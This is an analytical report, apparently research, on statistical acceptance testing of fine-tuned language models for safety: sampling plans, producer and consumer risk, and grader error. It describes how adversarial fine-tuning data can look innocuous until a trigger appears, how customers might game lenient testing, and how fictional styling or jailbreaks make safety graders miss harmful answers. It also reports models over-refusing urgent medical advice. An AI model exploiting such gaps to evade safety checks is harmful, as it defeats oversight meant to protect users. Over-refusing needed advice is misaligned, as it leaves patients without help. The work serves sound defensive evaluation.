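A security firm that breaks into its clients' systems, with permission, to find weaknesses needs a model that will discuss exploits, which are ways of taking advantage of software flaws. OpenAI's "illicit" category covers advice on how to commit illicit acts, and its published description does not mention an exemption for a customer's line of work. Microsoft does not let customers change the thresholds in its fine-tuning test. A relative standard would not help either, because the firm is paying for a model that complies more often than the base model.

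The same explanation of a security flaw can help a tester or a thief, so the wording of an answer may not be enough to determine whether it is a failure. The provider could write a rule that depends on context. Explaining a flaw for an authorized security test would pass, while helping to attack someone who had not agreed to it would fail. The acceptance test would include prompts of both kinds. Limits on hate, self-harm and everything else unrelated to the firm's work would stay the same.

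When a model is tuned for a low-resource language, one with relatively little text available for training, the base model may already be weak at refusing harmful requests in that language. Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026), in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, found that three models refused 87.9% of harmful requests in high-resource languages but 43.9% in low-resource ones. Fine-tuning can then do damage that an English test misses. Hawkins, Rawal and colleagues (2026), in *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning*, trained small models on 1,000 harmless examples in each of nine languages. After training in Portuguese, Gemma-3-4B complied with four times as many harmful Portuguese prompts as before. Versions of that model trained in languages other than English generally complied with fewer harmful English prompts than the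 base model did, so an English-only test would have suggested an improvement.

A new model that refuses less can still look safer if it often answers incoherently. *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026) reports on models of 3 to 14 billion weights that worked with retrieved web pages. Harmful answers fell from 64.3% in English to 52.7% in four lower-resource languages. When copyright cases were excluded, the rate stayed level on requests the models had understood and fell on those they had not. Incoherence can also make a model look less safe. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* describes a Qwen model that answered safety questions with single characters after training on multiple-choice science questions. An automatic grader marked many of those answers unsafe.

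A third label for unusable answers makes such a model easier to judge. Suppose the base model refuses 750 of 1,000 harmful requests and answers the other 250 harmfully. The fine-tuned model refuses 300, gives 200 harmful answers and gives 500 that make no sense. Its failure rate falls from 25% to 20%, so it would probably pass a non-inferiority test. Yet 40% of its coherent responses are harmful, and a little more training might make the rest coherent too. The provider should set a minimum for coherence in the customer's language and draw no conclusion if the model falls below it.

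A medical model's answer can be dangerous even if it contains nothing that a content rule forbids, such as violent, hateful or illicit material. For example, it might leave out an urgent scan that the patient needs. *First, do NOHARM* (2025) tests models on real consultations between physicians and specialists, and counts harm from what a model omits as well as from what it recommends. According to the summary in *No-Harm-Jury* (2026), models' recommendations could have caused severe harm in up to 24.6% of cases, and omissions accounted for more than 80% of the severe errors.

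A refusal can itself be a harmful omission. *IatroBench* (2026) argues that safety training that punishes dangerous statements but hardly punishes omissions teaches models to refuse when in doubt. A provider whose policy covers only what a model says could therefore accept a medical model that withholds urgent advice. To catch this, the provider would have to add medical requirements to its policy and have clinicians write the test cases. The NOHARM benchmark also measures the harm of doing nothing, which gives the provider a second baseline besides the base model.

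### Should the customer's declared use decide?

All three cases are reasons to ask customers what their model is for and to judge it by that use. The provider needs to know the use to choose a realistic test population, and the military definition of a major defect depends on the product's intended purpose. Declaring a use can also keep a legitimate customer from being refused over content its work requires.

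If a customer's declaration decides which prompts the provider uses, a dishonest customer can lie to get an easy test. Inspecting the training file and the model may not expose the lie. *Detecting adversarial fine-tuning* (2025) points out that an adversary's dataset can look completely innocuous and the model can appear benign until it encounters a trigger. An honest declaration can also go out of date. Williams and colleagues found that failure rates typically varied more during one model's time in service than between one model and the next, though updates to system prompts may explain part of that variation.

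The objection is much weaker when a declaration only adds tests. A customer gains nothing by falsely claiming to run a clinic if the claim adds medical cases to the usual tests. The objection matters most when a declaration relaxes a limit, as the security firm's would. The provider could then verify the firm's identity, restrict who can use the model and check whether real requests match the declared use. OpenAI's *Safety checks* describes one such control, under which the company may block individual users over suspicious biology or chemistry activity. A provider that lets customers download the weights gives up these controls, so it has little reason to relax a limit because of a declaration.

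## Sampling plans, producer's risk and consumer's risk

Once a provider has decided what counts as a failure and which prompts to draw, it must choose how many prompts to send, n, and how many failures to allow, c. These two numbers make up a sampling plan, written (n, c). The provider accepts the model if at most c of the n tests fail. Any such plan will sometimes reject a good model and sometimes accept a bad one, but the provider can calculate how often before testing.

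### From telephone parts to an ISO standard

Harold Dodge and Harry Romig developed these plans at Bell Telephone Laboratories in the 1920s. Their paper *A Method of Sampling Inspection* (1929) used probability theory to protect buyers from defective lots at the lowest inspection cost. Their *Single Sampling and Double Sampling Inspection Tables* (1941) provided ready-made plans that the Bell System was already using for its parts.

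Bell staff also helped design the US military's wartime plans, according to *The Continuing Evolution of the Military Standard 105D Sampling System* (1982). Those plans grew into MIL-STD-105, the Department of Defense standard described earlier, which companies around the world adopted. The army stopped supporting it in 1995, but its civilian successors, the American ANSI/ASQ Z1.4 and the international ISO 2859-1, remain in use. ISO published a new edition of ISO 2859-1, *Sampling procedures for inspection by attributes*, in January 2026.

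### Who bears each risk

Under a sampling plan, the producer's risk is the probability of rejecting a model whose failure rate is acceptable. The consumer's risk is the probability of accepting a model whose failure rate is high enough that it should be rejected. NIST's *What kinds of Lot Acceptance Sampling Plans (LASPs) are there?* explains that the producer suffers from the first error and the consumer from the second.

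In a fine-tuning service, the customer is the producer. If the provider wrongly refuses a model, the customer loses the time spent on it and perhaps a product launch, even if the provider waives the training fee. Dodge and Romig used "consumer" for whoever receives the product after inspection, which here means the people who use the model. A model can also harm people who never use it, such as a loan applicant whom a bank turns down on the model's recommendation.

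In industry, suppliers and buyers can negotiate these limits. *Attribute Sampling Plans*, a chapter of an online textbook, describes a supplier and a buyer who agree on an acceptable failure rate, while the buyer decides what rate to treat as rejectable. Fine-tuning providers set both limits themselves, and users and third parties have no say. Customers learn immediately when their model is rejected and can complain if they think the decision was wrong, but people harmed by a wrongly accepted model may not know that anyone tested it. A provider that adjusted its plan in response to complaints would therefore probably make it too lenient.

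### The probability of accepting a model

Let p be the model's failure rate on the test population. If the provider draws each prompt at random and sends it once, each test fails with probability p. In three tests, a single failure can occur on the first, second or third test. Each of these outcomes has probability p(1 − p)², so the probability of exactly one failure is 3p(1 − p)².

The same reasoning works for any number of tests. A particular sequence with k failures and n − k passes has probability pᵏ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, and there are n!/(k!(n − k)!) such sequences. The plan accepts the model if k is anything from 0 to c, so the probability of acceptance is

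P(accept) = Σₖ₌₀ᶜ [n! / (k!(n − k)!)] pᵏ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

This is the binomial distribution summed from 0 to c. It is exact for a model as long as the draws are random, but for a factory lot it is an approximation that works well only if the lot is much larger than the sample.

A plan's operating characteristic curve plots the probability of acceptance against p. NIST's *Choosing a Sampling Plan with a given OC Curve* works through a plan with 52 tests that allows three failures. It accepts 99.8% of lots with 1% defective items, 73.9% of lots with 5% and 22.3% of lots with 10%. A perfect plan would accept every lot with p up to some limit and none beyond it, so its curve would drop straight down at that limit. This would require inspecting every item, which is impossible for a language model, but running more tests makes the curve steeper.

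### A plan for failure rates of 0.5% and 2%

To design a plan, the provider fixes two points on the curve. Suppose it considers a failure rate of 0.5% acceptable and 2% rejectable, and wants a producer's risk of at most 5% and a consumer's risk of at most 10%. *Attribute Sampling Plans* gives 5% and 10% as the standard values. The two conditions are

P(accept at p = 0.005) ≥ 0.95

P(accept at p = 0.02) ≤ 0.10

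There is no direct formula for n and c, but a computer can find them by trying c = 0, 1, 2 and so on. For each c, it looks for the smallest n that brings the consumer's risk down to 10%, then checks the producer's risk:

| Failures allowed (c) | Prompts needed (n) | Producer's risk at 0.5% | Average tests per acceptable model, if each refusal costs 1,000 more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 114 | 43.5% | 549 |
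| 1 | 194 | 25.3% | 447 |
| 2 | 265 | 14.8% | 413 |
| 3 | 333 | 8.8% | 421 |
| 4 | 398 | 5.1% | 449 |
| 5 | 462 | 3.0% | 492 |

Allowing four failures narrowly misses the 5% target, so the smallest plan that meets both risk targets has 462 prompts and allows five failures. Rounding up to 465 prompts leaves a small margin, with a producer's risk of 3.1% and a consumer's risk of 9.6%. This plan can accept a model that fails on 1.1% of the prompts, more than double the acceptable rate, because a model with a true failure rate of 0.5% will often exceed that rate in a sample by chance.

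The plan that allows no failures needs only 114 prompts for nearly the same consumer's risk, but it refuses about 44% of models at the acceptable rate, because even a good model has to pass all 114. The US military adopted zero-failure plans in 1996 in the standard MIL-STD-1916. According to *Attribute Sampling Plans*, the reasoning was that organizations committed to continuous improvement would not want a plan that tolerates defects. That is a reasonable goal for a factory that can keep improving one production line, but a customer with a single finished model gets little from a zero-failure plan except a high chance of refusal. Such a plan can still make sense for harms so serious that the limit is far below 2%.

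The last column of the table adapts a calculation by Dodge and Romig. When a lot failed, they had inspectors check every remaining item, so a plan with a small sample could require more inspections overall than one with a larger sample. In their example, a lot of 1,000 items required an average of 340 inspections with a plan that allowed no defects and 205 with a plan that sampled 170 items and allowed two. A provider cannot check all of a refused model's answers, but it may have to investigate the refusal or test a retrained version. If that costs as much as 1,000 tests, the cheapest plan allows two failures and refuses 15% of acceptable models. That plan might suit the provider's budget, but the calculation does not include the cost of a refusal to the customer.

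#### Are 5% and 10% the right targets?

Dodge and Romig chose a consumer's risk of 10% because they had found it the most useful in practice for telephone equipment. NIST gives 1% to 20% as the typical range for both risks. Hald (1978) objected in *On the Statistical Theory of Sampling Inspection by Attributes* to fixing the two risks without regard to lot size and other circumstances.

Extra tests of a language model are cheap if a machine grades them. Using 796 prompts, 71% more than in the smaller plan, and allowing up to seven failures cuts the chance of serving a model at the rejectable rate (the consumer's risk) from 10% to 1.0%. The producer's risk stays just under 5%. It's hard to see why a provider with an automatic grader would accept a 10% consumer's risk. The smaller plan would be easier to defend if doctors had to read every answer.

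These are the chances that each of the three plans accepts a model:

| True failure rate | 114 prompts, no failures | 465 prompts, up to 5 failures | 796 prompts, up to 7 failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 89.2% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 0.25% | 75.2% | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| 0.5% | 56.5% | 96.9% | 95.0% |
| 1% | 31.8% | 67.7% | 45.8% |
| 1.5% | 17.9% | 30.2% | 9.0% |
| 2% | 10.0% | 9.6% | 1.0% |
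| 3% | 3.1% | 0.5% | under 0.1% |
| 4% | 1.0% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |

The two targets don't specify how often a plan should accept models with failure rates between 0.5% and 2%. The 465-prompt plan accepts a model with a 1% failure rate about two times in three. If the provider doesn't want to serve such a model, it would need to lower the rejectable rate to 1%. Keeping the risks at 5% and 10% would then take about 2,480 prompts, with up to 18 failures allowed, because a 0.5% failure rate is much harder to distinguish from 1% than from 2%.

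A consumer's risk of 10% means that a bad model has a 10% chance of being served, not that 10% of the models served are bad. If 900 of 1,000 customers' models had a failure rate of 0.5% and the other 100 had a rate of 2%, the 465-prompt plan would serve about 872 of the good models and 10 of the bad ones, so about 1% of the served models would be bad. If half of the 1,000 were bad, that share would be about 9%. The plan would be the same in both cases, which supports Hald's objection.

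#### When the prompts are not independent

The calculation holds only if the tests are independent random draws, so rewording old prompts is a poor substitute for drawing new ones. A provider might write 93 scenarios and produce five versions of each, which also makes 465 prompts. In the worst case, all five versions of a scenario pass or fail together. The limit of five failures then allows only one failed scenario, and the chance of accepting a model that fails on 2% of scenarios rises from 9.6% to 44%. The producer's risk also rises, from 3.1% to 7.9%.

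*Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026), which covers tests of AI systems in general, suggests reweighting the results when existing test cases don't occur in the same proportions as they will in use. Reweighting can correct the estimated failure rate, but a failure on a common kind of request then counts for more than one on a rare kind, so the provider can no longer just compare the number of failures with c.

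The same work uses the normal distribution to calculate the number of tests from the two risks. This approximation can be unreliable when only a few failures are likely. For the targets here, the usual normal-approximation formula gives 388 prompts, but no maximum number of failures meets both targets at that size. Allowing four failures, for example, gives a consumer's risk of 11.2%.

### Thirteen categories at once

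OpenAI's rule that a model must pass in all 13 categories raises the chance of wrongly rejecting an acceptable model. If each category wrongly rejects 5% of acceptable models, the chance that such a model passes all 13 is 0.95¹³, or about 51%, so about 49% of acceptable models are rejected. With the 465-prompt plan, whose producer's risk is 3.1% per category, about 34% are rejected. With the zero-failure plan, fewer than one acceptable model in 1,000 would pass all 13 categories.

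These figures assume that results in different categories are independent, which would be true if the provider drew separate prompts for each. If it graded the same answers in several categories, failures for hate and for threatening hate would tend to occur together, and fewer models would fail in at least one category. The figures also assume that the model is exactly at the acceptable rate in every category. A model with half that rate in all 13 would fail the 465-prompt plan in at least one category only 1.6% of the time. The number of categories therefore poses much less risk to a customer who can improve a model beyond the minimum.

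The consumer's risk does not build up in the same way. *Multiparameter Hypothesis Testing and Acceptance Sampling* (Berger, 1980) considers products that must meet several standards, such as upholstery fabric that has to be strong, colorfast and fire-resistant. A fabric that burns too easily can be accepted only if it passes the fire test, however many other tests there are. If each test has a consumer's risk of at most 10%, so does the whole set, with no correction needed. Berger showed that the worst case is a product that just misses one standard and easily meets all the others. An example could be a language model with a 2% failure rate for self-harm instructions and almost no failures elsewhere.

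So the provider needs to correct only for wrongful refusals. The Bonferroni correction, a common method, divides the permitted risk by the number of tests. To keep the overall producer's risk at 5%, each of the 13 categories may wrongly refuse only 0.38% of acceptable models. The provider can achieve this by allowing more failures, by sending more prompts, or both:

| Plan in each category | Total prompts | Chance of refusing a model at 0.5% in every category | Chance of serving a model at 2% in one category and near zero in the rest |
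|---|---|---|---|
| 114 prompts, no failures | 1,482 | 99.9% | 10.0% |
| 465 prompts, up to 5 failures | 6,045 | 33.6% | 9.6% |
| 465 prompts, up to 7 failures | 6,045 | 3.4% | 28.7% |
| 710 prompts, up to 9 failures | 9,230 | 4.5% | 9.8% |

Raising the limit from five failures to seven requires no extra prompts and solves the customer's problem, but it triples the consumer's risk, which falls on people exposed to a bad model. Sending 710 prompts per category protects both sides but takes about 50% more prompts. The corrected risks only have to add up to 5%, so a provider could also loosen the limit for mild insults while keeping the limit for sexual content involving minors unchanged.

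Combining the categories into one overall failure rate would make the correction unnecessary. But a model that failed on 6.5% of prompts in one category and none in the other 12 would then pass, because its overall rate would be the acceptable 0.5%. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) lists as an open question whether one unacceptable risk should make a model's overall risk unacceptable. For a model about to go to the public, OpenAI's rule of blocking a model that fails any category seems right, because good results on hate speech don't protect a user who receives instructions for self-harm.

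### A second sample when the first is unclear

A provider can save prompts by testing in two rounds, because the first round is often enough to identify a very good or very bad model. In this method, called double sampling, the provider accepts the model after the first round if there are few failures and refuses it if there are many. If the result falls in between, the provider sends a second set of prompts and decides based on the total number of failures in both rounds. Dodge and Romig's tables included double sampling plans.

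The University of York's *Values Used in Deriving Double-Sampling Plans with a Specified p1 and p2* offers a suitable plan for rates of 0.5% and 2%, with 209 prompts in the first round and 418 in the second. With a small change to stop sooner on bad models, the rules are:

- Accept after the first round if there are zero or one failures.
- Refuse after the first round if there are five or more.
- With two, three or four failures, run the second round and accept if the total for both is at most six.

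The producer's risk is 3.3% and the consumer's risk is 9.6%, almost the same as for the single sample of 465 prompts. A model with a 0.5% failure rate needs 325 prompts on average, 30% fewer than the single sample, and one with a 2% rate needs 425. The saving disappears between these rates, where the average reaches 468 at a failure rate of about 1.4%. Any model that goes to a second round needs 627 prompts.

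*Attribute Sampling Plans* warns that double sampling is difficult when tests are slow or done elsewhere, as with food samples that take a laboratory two or three days to test. Automatically graded prompts have no such delay. If clinicians grade a medical model, however, the provider must keep them available for a second round that may not happen. Sequential testing extends double sampling by checking the evidence after every answer.

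The provider must fix the limits in advance and include first-round failures in the final total, or the second round is just a retest.

### Lighter tests for customers with a good record

The industrial standards also adjust the amount of testing based on a supplier's record. After poor results, inspectors switch from normal to tightened inspection, and after a long run of good results they may switch to reduced inspection. The 2026 edition of the ISO standard adds a further step, skip-lot inspection, in which inspectors accept some randomly chosen lots from a qualifying supplier without inspecting them.

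For one combination of lot size and quality limit, the American standard's normal plan samples 125 items and allows five defects. The tightened plan samples the same number but allows three, and the reduced plan samples 50 and allows two. The rules for switching between plans save work and give suppliers an incentive to improve. A provider could easily copy them for fine-tuning by running fewer tests for customers whose last ten models had passed.

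Switching between normal and tightened inspection can greatly reduce sampling when quality is steady. *Attribute Sampling Plans* describes a scheme that samples 50 items under normal inspection and 80 under tightened inspection, and accepts a lot if its sample has at most one defect. In the long run, the scheme separates good suppliers from bad ones about as well as a single plan that samples 120 items and allows two defects. A supplier whose lots always have 0.5% defects stays under normal inspection nearly all the time, so inspectors usually sample only 50 items, and the scheme accepts about 97% of the lots. If the lots always have 2.85% defects, repeated failures keep the supplier under tightened inspection, and the scheme accepts only about 33% of them.

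When a supplier's quality suddenly drops to 2.85% defects after a run of good lots, the first bad lot faces the easier normal plan, which accepts it 58% of the time. Factory inspectors may catch the decline over the next few lots, but a provider of fine-tuned models could already have served a bad model to thousands of users, and the customer's next job might be unrelated.

Reduced inspection raises the chance of serving a bad model. If the provider scaled down the 465-prompt plan in the same proportion as the American standard's example, it would send 186 prompts and allow two failures. A model with a 2% failure rate would then have a 28% chance of being served, up from 9.6%. If the provider instead kept the full plan but skipped testing for half of the customer's jobs at random, the chance would be 55%.

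A customer's record is useful only if it predicts how the next model will perform. ISO and the Department of Defense both intend their rules for a steady series of lots, and ISO says to apply them separately to each production process. Dodge and Romig warned against grouping batches made from different raw materials. In fine-tuning, the training data is the raw material, and a customer can change it completely between jobs. In Qi and colleagues' experiment, ten examples were enough to greatly change GPT-3.5 Turbo's behavior. Ten passes by a company's booking assistants are therefore very weak evidence about its first medical model.

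A dishonest customer could also build up a good record on purpose. Because small fine-tuning jobs are cheap, the customer could submit harmless datasets until the provider relaxed its tests, then upload a harmful one.

ISO's *Sampling procedures for inspection by attributes* (2020), a companion standard for isolated lots, fits most customers better. It covers one-of-a-kind lots and "job lots", which come from several sources in varying quantities. The standard starts from the quality that the consumer should rarely receive, usually with a consumer's risk below 10%. It does not reduce testing because of earlier results, so a fine-tuning provider that follows it gives every new model the full test.

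Some customers come close to having a single production process. A company might retrain the same booking assistant every month, using the same base model, settings and source of messages. The provider could keep a separate record for that pipeline and return to full testing whenever any part of it changed. But the provider would first need evidence that the pipeline produces consistent results, because repeating a job on the same data can still produce a less safe model, as Fraser and colleagues' experiments with random seeds showed. A provider with many repeated jobs should check its own records to see how often a bad result follows a good one before it reduces any test.

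Tightening the test after a customer's model fails is safer for users, but the usual method, allowing fewer failures, also rejects more acceptable models. Cutting the limit from five failures to three in the 465-prompt plan lowers the consumer's risk to 1.6% but raises the producer's risk to 20.5%. A customer who once damaged a model by accident would then face about a one-in-five chance that the next one is rejected, even if it is acceptable. The provider could instead use the 796-prompt plan, which lowers the consumer's risk even further and still accepts 95% of models at the acceptable rate.

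## Errors made by the grader

The risk estimates in the previous section are correct only if the provider recognizes every failure it sees. A language model usually labels the answers, because people can't read thousands of them for every customer. This grader misses some failures and flags some acceptable answers. When failures are rare, false alarms can easily outnumber them.

### How grading errors change the observed failure rate

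Two numbers describe a grader's errors. The true positive rate, t, is the probability that it flags an answer that really is a failure. The false positive rate, f, is the probability that it flags an acceptable answer. If the model's true failure rate is p, the grader flags a share t of the failures and a share f of everything else, so the observed failure rate is

q = tp + f(1 − p) = f + (t − f)p

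Suppose t is 90% and f is 1%. The grader will flag 1% of the answers from a model that never fails. If a model fails 0.1% of the time, it will flag 1.089%. To tell these models apart, with a 5% chance of refusing the perfect one and a 10% chance of accepting the other, the provider needs about

n = [1.645√(q₀(1 − q₀)) + 1.282√(q₁(1 − q₁))]² / (q₁ − q₀)²

graded answers, where q₀ is 0.01 and q₁ is 0.01089. That comes to about 110,000. With a perfect grader, 2,302 answers would be enough, because a single failure would settle the question.

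Grading errors also upset the plan from the previous section that sends 465 prompts and allows five failures:

| Result under the 465-prompt plan | Perfect grader | Grader with t = 90%, f = 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses a model that never fails | 0% | 32% |
| Refuses a model that fails 0.5% of the time | 3.1% | 66% |
| Serves a model that fails 2% of the time | 9.6% | 1.0% |

If the provider knows the grader's error rates, it can design a plan for the observed rates of 1.445% and 2.78%. Bringing the risks back to 5% and 10% takes about 970 answers, with up to 20 flags allowed. This is roughly twice as many answers as would be needed with a perfect grader.

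The provider can test fewer answers if a person reads every flagged answer and counts only the confirmed failures. If the person makes no mistakes, false alarms no longer matter, and the observed rate becomes tp. The provider then needs about 514 answers and has to read between 7 and 14 flags on average. Even distinguishing 0.1% from zero takes only about 2,560 answers instead of 110,000, with fewer than 30 flags to read. Reading the flags doesn't recover the failures the grader missed, so the provider still has to know t.

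### A test that allows for unknown error rates

Rearranging the formula gives an estimate of the true failure rate from the observed one:

p = (q − f) / (t − f)

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) credits this correction to Rogan and Gladen, who published it in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies it to model graders. When failures are rare, the corrected estimate is very sensitive to f. If a grader with t = 90% flags 1.5% of answers, the estimated failure rate is 0.56% if f is 1%, but zero if f is 1.5%.

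Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, designed an acceptance test that takes the uncertainty in t and f into account. Their test starts from the assumption that the model's failure rate is at or above a limit L, and it passes the model only if the evidence against this is strong. It works as follows:

1. People label a small random sample of the model's answers, finding m₁ failures and m₀ acceptable answers.
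2. The grader labels the same answers, which gives estimates of t and f.
3. The grader alone labels a much larger sample of N answers.
4. The tester converts L into the share of answers the grader would flag at that limit, L′ = f + (t − f)L.
5. The model passes if the share of flags in the large sample is below

L′ − 1.645√[L′(1 − L′)/N + L²t(1 − t)/m₁ + (1 − L)²f(1 − f)/m₀]

The three terms under the root represent the uncertainty from the large sample, from estimating t and from estimating f. The factor 1.645 is meant to keep the consumer's risk at L, the chance of passing a model exactly at the limit, at 5%.

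Feng and colleagues simulated tests with a limit of 25%, 100 human labels and 10,000 graded answers. Suppose 25 of the 100 human-labelled answers are failures, and the estimates of t and f are 90% and 1%. L′ is then 23.25%, and the model passes if the grader flags fewer than 20.3% of the answers. A model therefore needs a true failure rate below about 21.7% to have a better than even chance of passing. This threshold would be 24.2% if the tester knew the grader's error rates exactly, and 17.9% if the tester had only the 100 human labels and no grader.

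The grader's error rates have to be estimated, and Feng and colleagues call the resulting loss the "Oracle Gap". Having the grader score more answers barely reduces this loss, because about 94% of the uncertainty in this example comes from the 100 human labels.

The method was tested on three public datasets, with new samples drawn 1,000 times in each experiment. Two consist of online comments and tweets. For these, the models under test were small classifiers, and a failure was a wrong label. The third, SafeRLHF, has human safety labels for answers by the language model Alpaca-7B. In the reported results, false passes stayed within the 5% target, and the method beat human labels alone when the grader was good. A competing method, prediction-powered inference, usually did better still. It starts from the failure rate that people found in the small sample and uses the grader's labels to make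 that estimate more precise.

#### When human labels alone are better

With large samples, the method is more likely than human labels alone to pass a good model only if

(t − f)² > [L²t(1 − t)/p + (1 − L)²f(1 − f)/(1 − p)] / [p(1 − p)]

A grader with t = 90% and f = 1% meets the condition when the limit is 25% and the true failure rate is 15%, because the left side is 0.79 and the right side is 0.35. When the limit is 2% and the true rate is 0.5%, the right side rises to 3.4, so the same grader makes the test worse. In that case, even a grader that caught every failure would need a false positive rate below about 0.5% to meet the condition.

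A random sample from a good model contains hardly any failures. If the true failure rate is 0.5%, there is a 61% chance that 100 human-labeled answers include none, in which case the tester cannot estimate t. A provider could measure t separately on a collection of known failures, but these would have to resemble the failures of the model under test.

#### The guarantee is approximate

*Noisy but Valid* claims in its abstract to control false passes in finite samples, but its theorem only limits the probability of a false pass to 5% plus an error term that shrinks with the square roots of N, m₁ and m₀. The theorem doesn't give the size of this term, so a provider can't use it to work out how many labels are enough. The authors warn that their normal approximations may be imprecise when failures are rare or the human-labeled set is extremely small, and they suggest exact binomial bounds as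 a future improvement.

The error can matter even in a sample as large as the one in the simulations. Suppose again that 25 of 100 human-labeled answers are failures, and that the grader's true rates are 90% and 1%. The grader has a 7% chance of catching all 25. If it does, the formula treats t as 100% with no uncertainty, and a model at the 25% limit will almost certainly pass. Including the other ways the estimates can go wrong, the chance of a false pass is about 9%, nearly double the target.

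### Whether error rates carry over to a fine-tuned model

The method allows for a change in the style of a model's answers, as long as the human-labeled answers come from the fine-tuned model itself. The theorem does not cover measuring the grader's errors once, on the base model, and reusing the results for fine-tuned models, as a provider with thousands of customers would be tempted to do.

A grader's error rates depend on the answers it grades. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (Broadwater and Broadwater, 2026) compared its grader's labels with a person's on 200 answers. The paper's figures imply that the grader caught 76% of failures and flagged 16% of acceptable answers. But in the main experiment, the grader flagged only 0.63% of all answers from one model, Gemma 3n E4B, so its false positive rate there must have been far below 16%. Plain refusals are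 probably much easier to grade than the 200 answers were. A provider that used the 16% figure to correct the results of a real acceptance test would badly overcorrect.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, measured the difference between two models directly, using biology exam questions. For one grader, t − f was 0.18 on answers by Gemma 3 12B and 0.53 on answers by Qwen 2.5 7B. Gemma was actually 4.8 percentage points more accurate, but when Fiedler corrected both scores with the same error rates, it appeared about 22 points less accurate, and the confidence interval excluded zero. The experiment did not involve safety, and a base model and its fine-tuned version may differ less than these two models, which come from different companies. It still shows that a correction can make a comparison worse, which is a particular concern for relative standards.

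Style alone can change a safety grader's error rates. *Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour and colleagues, 2025) tested four open graders on 100 answers, half of them harmful. The graders missed between 2% and 50% of the harmful answers and flagged between 10% and 22% of the harmless ones. A language model then rewrote the answers in other styles, and a human annotator confirmed that this didn't change how harmful they were. When the answers read like stories, one grader's miss rate rose from 12% to 36%. A customer who trains a model to write fiction would be making the same kind of change. Bullet points made little difference. The individual rates are rough because there were only 50 answers of each kind, and newer graders may be better.

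The effect on an acceptance test can be large. Suppose the provider uses the plan with 970 answers and up to 20 flags, designed for t = 90% and f = 1%, and the grader behaves differently on the customer's model:

| Grader's actual rates on the new model | Refuses a model at 0.5% | Serves a model at 2% |
|---|---|---|
| t = 90%, f = 1% (as assumed) | 5% | 10% |
| t = 66%, f = 1% | 2% | 36% |
| t = 90%, f = 2% | 74% | 0.2% |
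| t = 90%, f = 0.5% | under 0.1% | 37% |

In the second row, t drops by 24 points, the same drop that Eiras and colleagues found for stories. In the last row, the grader has improved and raises fewer false alarms, but the bad model is more likely to pass because the limit of 20 flags was set to allow for about ten false alarms.

Incoherent answers can instead raise f. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* reports this for a Qwen model that answered safety questions with single characters.

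The worst published results for graders come from deliberate attacks. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports that four safety graders were on average only slightly better than chance when checked against human labels on attacked models. People labeled only answers that another grader had flagged, so the easy cases were missing. Graders should do better in an ordinary acceptance test, but they could have some of the same problems if the test includes jailbreaks.

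A provider's most practical protection is to have people read the flagged answers for every model, which makes changes in f irrelevant. Misses are harder to check. If a model fails 0.5% of the time and the grader misses a tenth of the failures, only about one unflagged answer in 2,000 is a missed failure, so reading a random sample of unflagged answers would be nearly useless. The provider could instead take known harmful answers, rewrite them in the style of the customer's model, as Eiras and colleagues did, and count how many the grader catches.

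### Randomness in the tested model

Even a perfect grader can give different results on the same weights, because the model's answers vary. Fraser and colleagues ran the same 440-prompt safety test five times on each of several models. The scores varied between runs, generally more for fine-tuned models than for their base models.

Larsen, in *The Instability of Safety* (December 2025, revised October 2026), studied how often this randomness changes a refusal into something else. Four open models with 7 to 12 billion weights each answered 876 harmful prompts 20 times, using five random seeds at each of four temperatures (the setting that controls how random a model's word choice is). A grader labeled each answer as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. Between 18% and 28% of prompts, depending on the model, received more than one label.

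For Llama 3.1 8B, Larsen also calculated how often a smaller number of answers gave the same label as the majority of all the answers to that prompt:

| Answers per prompt | Temperature 0 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 1.0 | All temperatures together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98.7% | 95.1% | 92.8% | 90.3% | 92.5% |
| 3 | 99.7% | 97.4% | 96.0% | 94.8% | 95.1% |

Across all temperatures, it took three answers to reach 95% agreement with the majority, and ten reached 97.8%. These figures are somewhat too high because the smaller samples were part of that majority. They also include some noise from the grader. When Qwen 2.5 7B gave exactly the same answer five times at temperature 0, the grader gave mixed labels for 9 of 154 prompts.

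An acceptance test measures how often a model fails across a population of prompts, and one answer to each randomly drawn prompt estimates that rate without bias. Larsen recommends at least three answers per prompt, which is sensible for deciding whether a model usually refuses a particular request. In an acceptance test, however, the majority label can mislead, because a model that complies with a request 40% of the time would count as refusing it.

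In their main experiment, Broadwater and Broadwater sent 5,694 prompts to Qwen 2.5 7B, first five times each and then, in a separate run, 150 times each. The observed failure rate hardly changed, from 7.50% to 7.54%, but the number of prompts that produced at least one failure doubled from 771 to 1,554. Repeated sampling therefore helps find rare failures on particular prompts but adds little to an estimate of the overall rate.

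The share of prompts for which Llama gave mixed results rose from 5.1% at temperature 0 to 23.6% at temperature 1.0, so the provider should run the acceptance test at the settings the customer will use.

### Why repeated answers count for less than new prompts

Answers to the same prompt tend to succeed or fail together, as do answers to reworded versions of one scenario, so another attempt at the same prompt provides less information than a new prompt would.

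The design effect, a standard formula from survey statistics, measures the loss. Suppose the provider draws m prompts at random and collects k answers to each. Prompt x has its own failure probability f(x), as in the earlier definition of the failure rate, and these probabilities average p over the population. A single result has variance p(1 − p). Two results from the same prompt have a covariance equal to the variance of f(x) between prompts. Dividing the second by the first gives their correlation:

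ρ = Var(f(x)) / [p(1 − p)]

Adding up the variances and covariances of all mk results, the variance of the observed failure rate is

[p(1 − p) / mk] × [1 + (k − 1)ρ]

The last factor is the design effect. The mk answers are worth only as much as

mk / [1 + (k − 1)ρ]

answers to different prompts. If every prompt has the same failure probability, ρ is zero and repeated answers are as good as new prompts. If each prompt either always fails or never does, ρ is one and repeating it adds nothing.

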